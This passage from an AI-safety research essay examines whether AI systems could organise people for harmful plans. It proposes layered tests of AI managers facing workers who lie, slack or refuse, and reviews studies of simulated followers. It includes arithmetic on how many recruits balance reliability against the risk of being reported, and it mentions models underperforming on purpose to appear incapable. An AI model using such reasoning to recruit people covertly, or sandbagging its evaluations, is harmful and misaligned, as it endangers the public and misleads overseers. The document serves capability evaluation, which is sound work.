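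Involving many people doesn't seem to require this by itself. One kind of listing on RentAHuman offered up to 500 places for people to follow a social media account. Each person does the same small thing, and none has to know about the others. The reply is stronger for plans with different roles that depend on one another. Suppose a plan has five roles and each recruit has a 20 percent chance of turning up, roughly the rate among people who had accepted invitations to the June event. With one recruit per role, the chance of filling all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

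Recruiting ten people for each role raises the chance of filling every role to 57 percent, and recruiting twenty raises it to 94 percent. An AI system could easily contact that many people. But if each recruit also has a 1 percent chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance of filling every role without being reported is 34 percent with 50 recruits and 35 percent with 100. Beyond a certain point, extra recruits increase the risk of exposure as much as they improve reliability. Paid workers might turn up more often than party guests, and many would have no reason to be suspicious, so these figures illustrate the tradeoff but don't predict how a real plan would go.

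The evidence on lasting projects favours the defender. The persuasion effects mostly faded within months, and the only people who worked for an AI agent over a longer period had a human company guaranteeing their jobs. Deception is also harder to maintain over time. The Stockholm baristas noticed at once that an order for eggs made no sense in their kitchen, and people who worked on a harmful project for months would have many chances to notice that something was wrong.

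It is less clear that people refuse a task once they can see it is wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing, posted through the ordinary website, that offered $60 an hour to pose as another person in job interviews and daily work meetings and required discretion. A related listing from the same source attracted 72 applications. Applying takes little effort, and helping with a dishonest job application is very different from helping with violence. Still, the applications suggest that an openly dishonest task can attract plenty of interest if it pays well.

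Even when a plan needs informed consent, an AI system may be able to find people who would give it. The petition experiments suggest that persuasion works best at getting sympathizers to act. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes depended mainly on a small group of committed leaders, so a plan might need only a few willing people. However, signing a petition is a much smaller step than joining such a group, and no experiment has tested whether an AI system could persuade sympathizers to join one.

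Researchers could test the harmless part of this directly by giving groups of six volunteers a joint project lasting several weeks, such as collecting and sorting donations for a food bank, and randomly assigning each group a human or an AI leader. Volunteers would know which kind of leader they had, receive no pay and be free to leave. If half of the human-led groups and 30 percent of the AI-led groups finished, a study with about 90 groups of each kind would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 1,080 people, far fewer than in either set of persuasion experiments, but each would have to take part for several weeks instead of a quarter of an hour.

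## Adding lying, slack and refusal to the test, and what the result supports

A trial in which volunteers follow a leader for several weeks is slow and needs many people, so a developer would probably want to try something faster and smaller first. The developer could keep the assignment test and add what it leaves out. The tester would still have a table of the workers' true skills and know the best assignment, but the manager couldn't see the table, and the workers might not do what the plan requires.

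### A procedure for a harder test

The tester begins with the plain test and then adds three layers, one at a time:

1. Hide the true table and give the manager the workers' own figures, a known share of which are false.
2. Let output depend on effort, and let effort depend on the task, the pay and how the manager treats the worker.
3. Let workers refuse a task, bargain over it or leave.

In every layer, the score is the team's output divided by its maximum possible output, which is 20 units for Ana, Ben and Cy.

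The false reports should come from workers with a motive, such as Ana's wish to avoid task 2, because random errors average out. The manager also needs some way to catch a lie, such as old production records or a trial day, because otherwise this layer mostly measures luck.

Knowing the share of false reports lets the tester work out how well a perfect reasoner would do with the same evidence. Suppose Ana reports that she produces 4 units at task 2, and there is a chance *q* that she can really produce 7. Moving her there yields 20 units if she lied and 17 if she told the truth, for an average of

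20*q* + 17(1 − *q*) = 17 + 3*q*

Leaving her at task 1 produces 18 units either way, so moving her is worthwhile only if *q* is above 1/3. If *q* is 1/5, a perfect reasoner with no other evidence leaves her at task 1 and loses 2 units whenever she lied. The tester shouldn't hold that loss against the manager unless the manager could have given her a trial day and didn't.

To add effort, the tester multiplies each figure in the true table by how hard the worker tries. Ana might work at 60 percent of her full pace at task 2, at 100 percent if she gets a bonus of 1 unit a day, and at 50 percent if the manager checks on her every hour. The manager has to discover these rules. A bonus can cost more than the extra work is worth, so the tester should report the manager's spending along with the score.

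To add refusals, the tester gives each worker a secret lowest price for each task and a secret outside job offer. Ana may ask for more than her lowest price, and she leaves for good if the manager insists and her other offer is better. Workers should also be free to swap tasks among themselves, as many real workers are, because forbidding swaps would exaggerate how much a team depends on its manager.

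The tester also has to decide who plays the workers. A short program with fixed rules makes the results exact and repeatable, but no argument can persuade it. An AI agent can respond to what the manager says, but nobody knows exactly what its effort depends on. As a compromise, an AI agent could do the talking while a program sets the effort based on a few features of the conversation, such as whether the manager gave a reason. This would reward only the kinds of persuasion the tester had thought of.

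### Dividing the loss

Suppose a manager goes through all three layers and the team produces 13 of a possible 20 units, for a score of 65 percent. The tester wants to know why the team didn't produce the other 7.

Ana falsely reported 4 units at task 2. The manager then repeatedly picked the largest number left in the reported table, which put Ana on task 1, Cy on task 2 and Ben on task 3. Ben could have produced 8 units at task 1, so he refused task 3 and left. Cy resented this and worked at two thirds of his full pace.

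| Stage | Output | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Best matching in the true table | 20 | |
| Best matching in the reported table | 18 | 2 (bad information) |
| Matching that the manager chose | 17 | 1 (bad matching) |
| After Ben leaves | 15 | 2 (refusal) |
| With Cy at two thirds of full effort | 13 | 2 (slack) |

A tester who judged the plan against the reported table, and stopped there, would have given the manager 17/18, or 94 percent.

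The split between bad information and bad matching depends on which the tester counts first. If the tester starts with the manager's method, it explains all 3 units lost before Ben left and Ana's lie explains none, because this manager would have chosen the same matching from the true table, where 9 is also the largest number. Neither order is more correct. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders and here assigns 2 units to bad matching and 1 to bad information. To calculate it, the tester has to rerun the test with each cause switched off, for example by letting a solver choose the matching. That is easy with simulated workers but not with people, who remember the previous run.

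A solver would remove the loss from poor matching, and money might reduce the loss from slack. With a solver and three loyal workers who report honestly, work fully and accept any task, the same manager would get all 20 units. The score of 65 percent is therefore evidence about a manager with these particular workers. A developer who cites it has to argue that the people recruited for a harmful plan would lie, slack and refuse as much as these workers do.

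### Simulated workplaces so far

Parts of this test already exist. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes an AI agent that assigns workers to projects, proposes the schedule to them and learns from their replies. Workers can accept or reject their tasks. If no schedule satisfies everyone, a supervisor either confirms one of the rejected schedules or asks for a new one. The agent can also show supervisors how much the refusals changed the schedule's quality, which is close to the refusal loss in the table above.

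Maritan tested the agent in a simulated consulting firm with 20 workers. The agent started with no information about their skills or preferences, and learned from self-assessments, colleagues' comments and performance reviews written mostly by a language model. Most of these sources contained random noise and lasting biases, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-level skill scale. The noise averaged out as the agent collected more comments, but the biases did not. When Maritan removed the biases partway through, the agent's errors fell sharply.

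The scoring was much like a true assignment score. Maritan divided the outcome of each assignment, calculated from the workers' real attributes, by the best outcome available at the time. The scores tended to rise over the first 500 time steps as the agent learned more about its workers.

*StaffPro* still leaves out most of what makes Ana difficult. The biases are random, so nobody understates a skill to avoid a job, and workers always tell the truth about their preferences. Simulated workers are more likely to reject tasks they dislike, but the first workable schedule always goes ahead, so the agent learns from a rejection and never loses a worker. Outcomes depend partly on whether teammates get along, but no worker decides how hard to try.

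*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes another simulation, in which workers do leave. GPT-5 managed AI workers and simulated human workers through 20 projects, such as launching an airline route. A version of the manager that assigned every task at the start scored 0.50 out of 1 for completing the project's goals. A version that managed step by step scored 0.31, though it was better at keeping to the project's rules. The researchers suggest that a manager's interventions can sometimes do harm.

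The workers in this simulation joined and left at times fixed in advance. Their departures tested whether the manager could replan, but how the manager treated workers had no effect on who left or when.

### Whether simulated followers can stand in for people

A simulated follower is useful only if it lies, slacks and refuses in roughly the way people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large comparison of simulated and real people, though it covers customers. In the study, 451 people and 31 AI models played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

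The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the relevant information at once, and they were less likely than people to blame the agent when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

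If simulated workers are as agreeable as these customers, AI managers will score too high with them. That would weaken a warning based on a high score but strengthen a claim that a model can't lead, because a model that fails with agreeable workers would probably do even worse with real ones.

But a developer can't assume that the error always goes in this direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing which model played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people.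 The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. In a leadership test, simulated followers with the same difficulty could make a capable leader score poorly.

Customers also differ from workers in that they come to the agent for help, such as a refund, and don't need persuading to accept it. A manager often has to ask workers for something they would rather not give.

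The evidence on leadership itself is more encouraging. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six human teams and six teams of GPT-4o agents. Each team of one leader and three followers solved puzzles, such as identifying a strange fish and the virus that had infected it. Each member held some clues that nobody else had, and some clues were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues in time and then divide 100 percentage points among five possible answers.

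Leaders made a large difference with both kinds of follower. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation (SD) better raised a team's result by about 0.65 SD. Leaders one SD above average solved 53 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 10 percent for those one SD below average.

People who led human teams well also tended to lead AI teams well. The correlation was 0.81 after a correction for noise, and 0.69 after the researchers also controlled for hard skills, such as typing speed and the ability to solve similar puzzles alone. The uncorrected figures, 0.67 and 0.52, better reflect what a tester would see with six teams of each kind.

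If someone used the AI test to reject everyone in the bottom half, about 33 percent of those rejected would be above-median leaders of people, based on the correlation of 0.52 and the same assumptions that gave 43 percent for the Assignment Game. With the corrected correlation of 0.69, the figure would be about 26 percent. Leading simulated followers therefore seems to predict leadership better than assigning fictional workers does, although the two experiments used different team tasks.

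The Assignment Game score was among the strongest predictors of success with both kinds of follower, along with intelligence and emotional perceptiveness, even though these leaders had no workers to match to tasks. The score may therefore predict leadership largely because it reflects general ability, as the earlier laboratory results also suggested.

The clearest difference between human and AI followers involved emotion. Leaders whose messages expressed one standard deviation (SD) more positive emotion than average scored 0.245 SD higher with human teams and 0.115 SD higher with AI teams. The AI result is not significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers conclude that emotion matters less in the AI test, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap could be chance. If it is real, a test with simulated followers would underrate leaders who are good at encouraging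 people, and the error would be largest in the layer that tests effort.

None of the followers, human or AI, had an obvious reason to hide a clue or refuse to help. The study therefore supports using simulated followers to test how well a leader gathers information from people who want to cooperate, but it doesn't show that simulated followers can imitate Ana.

The leaders were also all human, so the study does not validate the test for AI leaders. Reading and combining two dozen clues under time pressure separates good human leaders from bad ones, but almost any recent model can do it, so the test might not distinguish between models. A model leading copies of itself might also find them unusually easy to understand. And people may respond differently to a message when they know an AI wrote it.

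### The missing experiment

To validate the test for AI leaders, researchers would have to randomly assign AI managers to several human teams and compare the results with the managers' scores in simulation. None of the experiments described so far did this with an AI manager that decided who did what.

Some studies came close to testing how well an AI manager leads, but they measured how people regard one. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) randomly gave human teams a manager described as either an experienced person or a trained algorithm. The manager only chose the team's best player, who received an extra £0.50. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reported a similar experiment, in which the choice was in fact random and participants learned this afterwards.

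The technical obstacles seem small. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes an online workspace for randomized experiments in which an AI can do everything its human teammates can, including chatting and editing text and images. The software records every message, edit and keystroke.

The experiment could measure the same four losses as the layered test. Workers would first take solo tests, with pay for good results, to give the researchers something close to a true table. They would then describe their own skills to the manager, who would not see the test results. The researchers would compare these descriptions with the results to identify false reports. They would estimate slack by comparing how fast people worked with their solo speed, and the workspace would record refusals and departures. The manager would also have a small budget for bonuses.

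Figures from the earlier laboratory experiment by Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues suggest how large the study would need to be. With 300 teams, researchers could estimate a model's average contribution to within about 0.1 SD. If human managers led another 300 teams, four each, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD, the gap between an average human manager and one who is one SD better. If every team had two workers and every worker served in four teams, the study would need about 300 workers. The earlier experiment was larger, so this is feasible for one model. Checking whether the simulated scores rank models correctly would require a larger study with many models.

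Participants would need to agree beforehand that their manager might be an AI and that they might not be told which kind they had until the end. The researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone about who made the decisions, because the model would be managing. They could tell half of the participants at the start what kind of manager they had, and the other half at the end. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the result came from the AI label and how much from what the manager wrote.

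Workers should be able to refuse any task or quit without losing their basic pay. This protects them and makes the test harder for the manager, since most bosses can at least threaten to stop someone's wages. A model that kept its team together under these rules would have done so without that pressure.

The work should be harmless, and the model should be able to reach people only through the experiment's chat. A person should read the messages as they arrive and stop the session if the model sends threats, requests for personal details or false promises about pay. Masters and colleagues warn that AI managers can invade workers' privacy by monitoring them, and that workers may get the blame when an automated system fails. The researchers should therefore not pass anyone's performance records to an employer.

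Testing the model at its best carries a further risk. If the researchers train it to lead people more effectively, they create a more capable organizer than the original. They should limit access to that version and not release it.

These conditions make the experiment less realistic. If the model isn't allowed to lie to workers, researchers can't measure how much it would gain by lying to them, and would have to study such tactics with simulated followers only. Goemans and colleagues also caution that people in a study may have different motives from people in the real setting. Someone who sorts puzzles for an AI manager for an afternoon's pay might refuse to help it break the law, while someone indifferent to puzzles might work hard for a cause.

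### Poor assigners who lead anyway

Even a test with realistic followers faces the objection that a leader doesn't have to be good at assigning tasks. Suppose the manager gives Ana task 3, Ben task 2 and Cy task 1, which is the worst matching and produces 12 units. If the workers care about the total and may swap tasks, Ana and Cy can swap to reach 18 units. Ana and Ben can then swap to reach 20. In larger teams, people who swap only in pairs can get stuck below the best matching, but they may still recover much of the lost output.

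A refusal can have the same effect. In the example where the team ended with 13 units, Ben was right that task 3 was a waste of his time. If he had stayed and swapped with Cy, output would have risen from 17 to 18 units. Refusal would then have counted as a gain of 1 unit in the division of losses.

A human ally who believes in the plan and knows the people involved could also draw up the rota while the AI system recruits and encourages them. The ally needs no rare skill, only a solver and a filled-in table, which weakens a defender's possible objection that such an ally may be hard to find.

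A tester can check how much this matters. Goemans and colleagues distinguish tests in which an AI system works alone from tests in which people work with its help, and recommend choosing between them based on the risk. In a layered test, the tester could run the same model once alone, once with workers who may swap tasks, and once with a human helper who assigns the tasks. If the score rises sharply with help, the model's low score when working alone was poor evidence that it couldn't lead a harmful project.

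### What each result would support

Any claim that a model lacks an ability, if based on these tests, requires up to three assumptions: that the testers brought out the model's full ability, that they did not withhold a solver, and that the followers behave like the people the plan would involve.

A model's full ability is much easier to establish on the plain test than on the other layers. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. A program can compute the best matching for a training example, but not the best reply to a worker who threatens to quit. A model trained against simulated followers may also learn to exploit their quirks, and its high score would then be little evidence of how it would do with people.

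Since a solver makes the plain test trivial, a low score there will usually mean that the tester withheld a tool or that the model failed on purpose. A low score on every layer would best support a claim of inability, but few capable models will score that way if they are trying. Most will do well on the plain test, so the claim will depend on how they do with people who lie, slack and refuse.

Goemans and colleagues use "defeater" to mean a specific way a safety argument could fail, and want developers to state defeaters openly. The table below lists the main defeaters for each result and the strongest claim the result could support in a safety case. "Low" means below a threshold that the developer has justified from a particular harmful plan, as the adequacy condition for proxy tasks requires.

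| Result | Strongest claim | Assumptions it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on the plain test | The model can't reliably match workers to tasks, even from an accurate table. Nothing follows about whether it can organize people. | Full ability; no solver withheld | The model succeeds with a better prompt or a few lines of code, or it underperformed on purpose. |
| High on the plain test only | The model can plan the work, but it could not get followers like those tested to report honestly, work hard and stay. | Full ability, including in conversation; realistic followers | The plan would attract committed followers who need little managing, or a person with authority would carry out the model's plans. |
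| Low on every layer | Working alone, the model is unlikely to get a group like those tested to produce what the stated plan needs. | Full ability; no solver withheld; realistic followers, checked against people | Followers sort themselves, a human ally does the assigning, or the plan needs less output than the developer thought. |
| High on every layer | The developer can't claim inability and needs another argument, such as control measures. The model can organize followers like those tested to do harmless work. | Realistic followers, for the claim about organizing | The simulated followers were too agreeable, or the model exploited their quirks. This would undermine the claim about organizing but would not establish inability. |
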